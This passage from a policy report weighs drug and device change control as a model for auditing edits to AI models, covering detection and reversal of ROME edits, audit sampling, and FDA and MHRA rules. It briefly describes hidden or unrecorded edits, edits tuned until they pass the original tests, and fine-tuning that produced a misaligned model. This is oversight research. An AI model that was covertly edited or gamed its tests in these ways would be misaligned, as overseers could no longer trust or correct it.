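Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. They collected 600 matrices, each edited to insert one new answer. They then placed each matrix in a layer and trained the rest of the layer to output the inserted answer. On new ROME edits, this method recovered the inserted answer 99% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 91% for Qwen2.5-7B. The auditor of the medicines assistant might learn that somebody had inserted "40 mg", but would still have to find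 out for which medicine.

To reverse an edit, researchers split the edited matrix into rank-one pieces and deleted the largest few, where the edit tends to be concentrated. At best, this restored the original answer for 94% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in Llama 3 and 63% in Qwen2.5. The same technique can help show whether a matrix has been edited. As the researchers deleted more pieces, GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations of the same unrelated text if the matrix was edited, and 1.37 if it was not. For Llama 3 the gap was smaller, 1.84 against 1.36. The main experiments used single rank-one edits, so finding no sign of an edit would be weak evidence that nobody had fine-tuned the model.

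Deleting whole parts also destroys edits worth keeping. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, shrink only the parts linked to chosen edits. In a test with GPT-2 XL and ROME, the model's answers about the remaining edits stayed the same in 74% of cases, compared with 21% when whole parts were deleted. The method assumes somebody has already identified the bad edits and that there aren't too many. It would mainly help a company that has inherited an edited model without the earlier file.

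### Contracts that restrict testing

Six of the nine providers on the scorecard have terms that could stop outsiders from running such tests. Cohere prohibits benchmarking outright, although it has the second-highest transparency score. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, and they could interpret this to cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause in July 2025, and that benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports.

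One proposal is a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. The notice should come after the test, because a provider with advance warning could treat the tester's account differently. The condition about commercial purposes also needs care, because it could exclude paid auditors and companies checking a model they have built a product on, who have some of the best reasons to test.

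### What a drug inspector can do

Drug inspectors have a legal right of access that doesn't depend on a company's terms of service. Section 704 of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets FDA officers enter a drug factory at reasonable times after showing their credentials and a written notice. For prescription drugs, they can examine records, processes and controls that bear on whether the product is lawful, though not most financial, pricing or personnel data. They can also take samples, but must leave a receipt. The FDA can demand records before a visit or instead of one. If a company delays, limits or refuses an inspection, the drugs made there are legally considered adulterated, and the company can't legally sell them.

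European regulators have some comparable powers over AI. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the provider's documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access through the model's interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. The article doesn't give it a right to arrive unannounced at a data centre. For high-risk AI systems, national authorities can make unannounced inspections and obtain samples under a false identity, and can do both remotely.

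The most useful inspection power to adopt is the power to take samples. An inspector who picks a bottle from the production line knows that the company didn't prepare it for the inspection. An auditor of a hosted model could similarly choose a live server and copy its weight file, prompts and steering vectors. Without such a sample, reading the provider's records would show only whether they are consistent.

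### An audit procedure

The following procedure is for an auditor who has these powers, or equivalent rights under a contract, and is examining a year of edits to the medicines assistant. The numbers are invented.

Before announcing the audit, the auditor runs inexpensive tests through the public interface for several weeks and notes the dates of any apparent changes. The auditor then copies the complete change log, so that nobody can add or alter entries after learning which ones the auditor has chosen. The auditor examines every edit that needed prior approval and a random sample of the others. If a log of 200 edits had ten faulty records, a random sample of 30 from the whole log would have an 81% chance of including at least one of them.

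For each chosen edit, the auditor starts with the earlier snapshot and repeats the edit using the recorded data and settings. The hash of the resulting model should match if the hardware and software are the same. On different hardware, small rounding differences can change the hash, in which case the auditor has to compare the weights directly.

The zorvadine record lists two rank-one changes to one matrix, one for the generic name and one for the brand name. Apart from rounding, the two snapshots should therefore differ only in that matrix, and the difference should have rank two. If the difference contains a third large rank-one piece, somebody made a change that the record omits.

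The auditor then repeats the provider's tests on a copy of the deployed model, using both the original prompts and new ones. The original prompts show whether the provider reported its results correctly, and new prompts can show whether engineers adjusted the edit until it passed the original tests. In the zorvadine case, when the system prompt omits the limit, about 80% of the answers about numbers of tablets should again be correct. A much higher score would also need explaining, because the auditor might have received a different model.

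To find unrecorded changes, the auditor checks that every hash in the response log has a matching change record. Each edit should start from the snapshot that the previous recorded edit produced, unless the change log shows a rollback or a separate branch. The auditor also compares the files and active feature edits on the live servers with the approved list, and asks for an explanation of every change that the earlier interface tests detected.

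Even this can miss a feature edit that was active for only part of the year, so the auditor should rerun a random sample of logged requests on the approved model with the recorded settings and random seeds, using a method such as *DiFR* to allow for rounding. If a hidden edit affected 0.03% of requests, a sample of 10,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. The provider should not choose the sample. If the provider deletes old conversations for privacy reasons, the auditor has to collect requests while the service is running, with users' permission.

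## How well drug and device change control fits AI models

Drug and device change control suits a finished AI product with a defined job, such as the medicines assistant, much better than the general-purpose model inside it. A provider can copy the record-keeping, the tiers and the comparison tests with few changes. Evidence is harder to provide, because a drug regulator knows what a product is for, while nobody can list everything people will ask a chatbot. Experience with medical AI doesn't show how well the approach fits AI models, because device makers have rarely reported retraining theirs.

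### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Most of the academic debate is about whether governments should license AI models before release, which is a bigger step than controlling changes to them. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine approval regulation, in which a company must run experiments that meet minimum standards and the government's licensing decision depends at least partly on the results. They conclude that simply copying this system would work badly for the most advanced models. Regulators would struggle to define the product, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms. Harm may also spread beyond the person who uses the model, and many companies share the work of building, adapting and running it.

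Change control avoids some of these difficulties. A hash defines the product exactly, and comparing two versions doesn't require estimating how dangerous AI is in general. But a fault in a popular model still spreads to every product built on it. The division of labour may be a bigger problem for edits than for licensing, because a modifier can change a copy of a model without the provider finding out.

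Stein and Dunlop (2023) were more favourable in *Safe before sale*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They wanted developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) to prove safety at approval gates, and they valued the FDA's access to company information throughout a product's life. Change control needs the same access, whether or not a regulator licenses the first version.

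### The missing intended use

The FDA judges a change to a device partly by whether it alters the intended use, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. The agency took up this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency sees these devices as different because they accept open-ended inputs, give variable outputs and perform several subtasks, and because their makers can change them through the model, the prompts, document retrieval or the guardrails.

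Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) had run into the same difficulty in February, when it held a workshop to try out a draft flowchart for identifying significant changes. The delegates came from industry, the National Health Service (NHS) and other regulators, and one test case was a language model that summarises patients' notes. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, the delegates agreed that extending a device from adults to children would probably be significant, but they couldn't agree on what counts as a new population when the maker has written "all patients". They also felt that nobody can judge significance from the technical change alone, which is one more reason not to sort edits by method or compute.

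The FDA regulates the product rather than the underlying model. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device maker must evaluate the finished device, whoever built the model. This works for the medicines assistant because its provider can describe its job in a paragraph. It works less well for the provider of the general model, who may edit the model without knowing which devices depend on it.

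For that case, the FDA suggests a voluntary "master file", in which the model's developer gives the agency confidential information that device makers can refer to. The lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to drug rules that let a gel capsule's maker show its recipe to the FDA without revealing it to the drug company (Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026)). Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The comparison is also loose, since a capsule has a single function and its maker seldom changes it suddenly. A master file would help with edits only if the developer had to update it before each edit. Without that requirement, a device maker is better off with a contract that guarantees a fixed snapshot of the model and advance notice of changes. Covington reports that the FDA is asking for views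 on such contracts.

### No approved version to compare with

Comparability testing starts from a product that a regulator has approved, but no regulator approved the first version of most AI models, and few models have a specification that defines a right answer. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) makes a related complaint about the FDA's discussion paper. Device makers derive their pass marks from written design requirements, but the FDA doesn't explain how to write such requirements for a system whose outputs vary. Lenz thinks the FDA should have settled this before discussing risk and testing.

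A comparison still needs a reference, but it doesn't have to be an approved one. The provider can fix a snapshot, record its hash and test every edit against it. Without approval, though, the provider has no assurance that the snapshot was good. The old medicines model gave every user 60 mg of zorvadine as a safe dose, so an edited model could match it perfectly and still cause overdoses. The provider therefore also needs absolute requirements for critical behaviour, such as "gives the maximum dose now in force". It can write a few dozen of these, but it has to judge helpfulness by comparison because it can't write an absolute requirement for it.

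Lenz also notes that US device rules call for new verification when the design changes, whereas a generative system's performance may drift without any distinct change. Although the weights of a fixed snapshot don't change, users' questions do change over time, and so do the right answers, as when the regulator lowered the zorvadine limit. Retesting on a schedule as well as after each edit would catch both kinds of change, and the FDA is considering such periodic retests.

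### Edits that outpace their reviewers

Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026 that medical regulation assumes a very long development time, and that AI has a much faster cycle (HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). In its account of the workshop, the MHRA accepts that even a limited change to an AI device may trigger reassessment under current rules, which could delay updates that only maintain performance. Freezing the product would not solve this because, as Ferrario and Hatherley argue, a system that nobody updates gradually becomes less suited to the conditions it is used in.

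Sorting edits into tiers can keep review time manageable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider makes 600 edits a year and a full review takes ten hours. Reviewing every edit in full would take 6,000 hours, the work of almost four people. Now suppose 120 edits need prior approval and a full review, 360 need only an hour each to confirm their tier, and the rest need no review because they leave the outputs unchanged. The total falls to 1,560 hours, or about one person's work. Most companies that can afford to run a large model can afford one reviewer.

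Testing is the tighter limit. At the advance approval plan's figure of 1,300 new prompts per edit, 600 edits a year would need 780,000 prompts. Combining the edits into weekly releases would cut that to 67,600. But it would also slow some edits down, because a combined release falls under the strictest tier that applies to any edit in it, and a failed test would no longer show which edit was at fault.

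Delaying a safety fix can also lead to deaths. The emergency route in the tier scheme deals with most of this objection, but it doesn't help when an ordinary improvement would have prevented some harm during its 14-day wait. A provider should therefore be willing to shorten the wait for customers who finish their tests early.

Making many edits also raises the problem of cumulative change. Delegates at the MHRA's workshop strongly agreed that cumulative change needs separate assessment, but could not say how much of it turns a device into a new one. The error budget and the comparison with every approved version partly address this, but the evidence for them comes from simulations of much simpler software.

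### Narrow tests and open-ended use

The most serious objection is that generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, which the FDA itself says, according to MedTech Dive. The agency is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of its knowledge, safety behaviour and communication. The maker would then confirm the results in a clinical setting, for instance through "shadow deployment", in which the device works on live cases without affecting anyone's care.

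A hospital can learn a good deal about a doctor from exams because human abilities and attitudes tend to go together. Somebody who has passed pharmacology and treats patients sensibly under supervision is unlikely to start recommending violence after a course on billing codes. But fine-tuning can separate a model's abilities from its attitudes, as happened with the model trained on insecure code. A test passed before an edit is therefore weaker evidence about the edited model than a medical licence is about a doctor a year later.

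In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, asks the FDA to test defined tasks under defined conditions. It objects to the word "competency" because the word suggests a general ability that generative AI devices may lack. Testing defined tasks is the right way to find out whether an edit achieved its purpose, but used alone it would miss any off-target effects outside those tasks.

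Drug regulators face a milder form of the problem. A trial covers a few thousand selected patients, doctors then prescribe the drug to other patients, and monitoring after approval has to find what the trial missed. The FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty about a generative device before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz doubts it will, because the agency has said similar things about other devices and been reluctant to act on them.

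This exchange is more attractive for edits to a hosted model than for a new device, because the provider can withdraw an edit within hours. But the exchange only works for harms that monitoring can detect. Many delegates at the MHRA's workshop thought an advance plan should not include changes whose effects the maker can't monitor. This is a sensible rule for AI models too, and it would exclude from such plans most fine-tunes that alter a model's manner or values.

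### Staff and access

FDA inspectors can enter a factory, but hardly any officials can do the equivalent at an AI company, except under the European Union's new powers. Even with access, few agencies have staff who could repeat a rank-one edit. The medical field has its own shortages. Jennifer Dixon, head of the British charity the Health Foundation, said in September that the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

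Outside review would be easier to fund than to give access to, because access takes a law or a contract. Drug makers have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and AI providers could do the same. The FDA is also considering whether qualified outside organisations could maintain test sets and run part of an assessment, according to Arnold & Porter. The scheme in the earlier sections instead uses a reviewer inside the company, who has full access but works for the people who want the release. Of all the objections, this one currently has the weakest answer, because an employed reviewer guards well against carelessness but poorly against managers determined to release.

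### What speaks for the comparison

Drug regulators have long managed without fully understanding how drugs work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't explain its main effect until 1971. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still debate how it works. Regulators relied instead on trials, manufacturing controls and reports of side effects. This weakens a common objection to applying medical rules to AI, which is that nobody fully understands how the models produce their answers. However, unlike patients taking a drug, some chatbot users deliberately try to make the product fail, so a low failure rate on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how a model will respond to determined attackers.

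In other ways, a model is easier to control than a drug. Laboratory tests usually destroy the tablets being tested, and the next batch always differs slightly. Copies of a weight file are identical, so a provider can run the same 100,000 conversations through the old and new versions, repeat the test a year later, and let an outsider repeat it too. A provider can also restore the old version of a hosted model, whereas a drug company cannot take back a tablet that a patient has swallowed. Providers cannot take back downloaded weights either, so they should test those at least as thoroughly as a drug maker tests its products.

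Tiers address the complaint that medical regulation overburdens small changes. The FDA's discussion paper rates a device by the harm a wrong output could cause and by how independently the device acts, from giving information to taking action by itself. The tier scheme for edits doesn't consider independence. The same dose error is more dangerous in an agent that orders medicines than in an assistant whose answers a pharmacist checks. A provider could therefore move an edit up a tier whenever the model can act without a person's approval.

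The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a grid creates sharp boundaries, and that companies will design products around those boundaries instead of the risks. Companies would do the same with edits. Any scheme with categories will have this problem to some extent, but companies have less reason to game a boundary if a reviewer can move an edit up a tier.

### How the medical rules have performed with AI

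The FDA accepted the first predetermined change control plans for AI devices in 2020, according to Covington, well before Congress explicitly authorized it to do so. Public records aren't enough to judge how well these plans work. The FDA's summaries may state that a device has a plan, but the maker records each change made under it in its own files. Even if many devices have plans, their makers could have made many updates under them or none.

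Evidence on updates in general suggests that makers seldom retrain their models. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than 2% of the AI devices on the FDA's list reported retraining on new data, while nearly a quarter reported new functions or marketing claims. The rules may have discouraged retraining, or makers may have seen no need for it, or they may have retrained without leaving a public record. The FDA's system has handled too few retrained models to show that it could handle hundreds of edits a year.

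In tests of models that detect collapsed lungs, performance fell by as much as 0.18 AUC at hospitals the models had not seen. Retraining on a new hospital's data recovered up to 0.23 AUC but made the models significantly worse at their original hospital. A regulator who checked only the new hospital would reasonably have approved the update without seeing the decline at the original one.

Recalls give a rough idea of how often problems surface after authorisation. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025) counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices, or about 6%. Around 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This supports close monitoring in the first months, but it is weak evidence about change control, because the count doesn't separate faults caused by later changes from those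 present at the start.

Outsiders often can't tell what evidence the FDA saw. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of older and more recent submissions that found makers persistently leaving out technical details needed to judge a model's reliability and its changes. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) audited 130 devices. The evaluations of 126 relied only on data collected in the past, and 93 devices had no publicly reported test at more than one site. Such audits rely on public summaries, and the agency's own files may contain more. Even so, the standard of public disclosure is one of the weaker parts of the medical system for an AI provider to copy.

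### What regulators say in 2026

Britain has produced the clearest official statement that the old approach needs changing. The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, and the Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. According to HTN, it found that existing rules were written mainly for products that change little and are easier for a regulator to judge in one assessment. Models need regular updates to stay safe, and the Commission thinks the current framework does not make this easy. It wants the MHRA to provide a way to authorise changes in advance. In earlier research for the Commission, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, though this doesn't show that any particular replacement would work.

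The Commission's recommendations of September 2026 also include "staged authorisations", which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates of learner drivers. A new model would start under close supervision and be approved for wider use based on its record. It would be monitored for as long as it was in use, and the regulator would have stronger enforcement powers. The same approach could apply to edits by returning a model to close supervision after a risky change, for the affected tasks only. In October the government accepted all 44 recommendations, and the MHRA opened a new round of its test programme on monitoring devices in use (Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026)). UK device law still has no formal provision for change control plans, though the MHRA supports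 their use.

On 20 October, US and British regulators discussed rules better suited to generative AI at an industry conference in Boston, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. The MHRA's Jessica Paulsen had announced beforehand that Britain was "moving from policy into practice", in the words of *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). The FDA is at an earlier stage. Its discussion paper leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers, and the options for controlling changes range from a note in the maker's files to advance authorisation. The FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice (RAPS's *GenAI*). Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, since the agency's main guidance on AI devices came years after its first discussion paper in 2019.

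Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules, outside the device system, for AI that academic hospitals develop and use themselves (RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*). These hospitals resemble those who modify general-purpose models, because they change a system for their own use and don't sell it.

Drug manufacturing has the oldest tradition of change control, and European regulators have been the most cautious about using AI in it. The European Commission's draft Annex 22 to the EU's manufacturing rules, released for consultation in July 2025, covers AI used in making medicines. For critical uses, it allows only static models that always give the same output for the same input, and it says companies should not use generative AI or large language models. A company that changes a permitted model must assess whether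 to retest it and justify any decision not to.

A provider can get much of that repeatability from a language model by fixing the random seed, the software and the hardware. The model then gives the same answer to the same words, but it may still answer a rephrased question differently. The draft's restriction therefore reflects a limit on what tests can establish, at least where a wrong output could spoil a batch of medicine.

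Similarly, US bank regulators excluded generative AI from their April 2026 guidance on model risk, so providers won't find a ready-made official procedure in banking either. Banks do have a long history of independent model review, and 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency called for "effective challenge" by informed people who were free to criticise a model. A bank could still apply that principle to an edited chatbot.

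The table sets out what each medical tool takes for granted and how far AI models meet the condition.

| Medical tool | What it presupposes | Do AI models meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal change record | The maker knows about every change | Yes for the provider's own weights and settings; often not for another company's model behind an alias |
| Notification tiers | Somebody can judge the possible harm before the change | Mostly for factual corrections; poorly for fine-tuning |
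| Established conditions | The company knows which settings affect quality | Partly: it can list files, prompts and feature edits, but not which behaviours each weight affects |
| Significance test for devices | A defined intended use and a cleared version | Yes for an authorised medical assistant; no for a general-purpose model |
| Comparability testing | A stable reference, and tests that can detect the harms that matter | The reference is better than any drug batch; the tests cover only part of open-ended use |
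| Predetermined change control plan | Tests can limit the side effects of planned changes | Plausible for narrow corrections; not for changes to manner or values |
| Master file | The supplier discloses its product and reports changes | Unproven: the FDA's version would be voluntary |
| Monitoring after release | Harm becomes visible and somebody reports it | Only partly: users may not notice a wrong answer, and may enjoy flattery |
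| Recall | The maker can reach every copy | Yes on the provider's own servers; no for downloaded weights |
| Inspection | A legal right of entry and inspectors with the right skills | Partly in the EU; elsewhere it mostly depends on the provider's consent |
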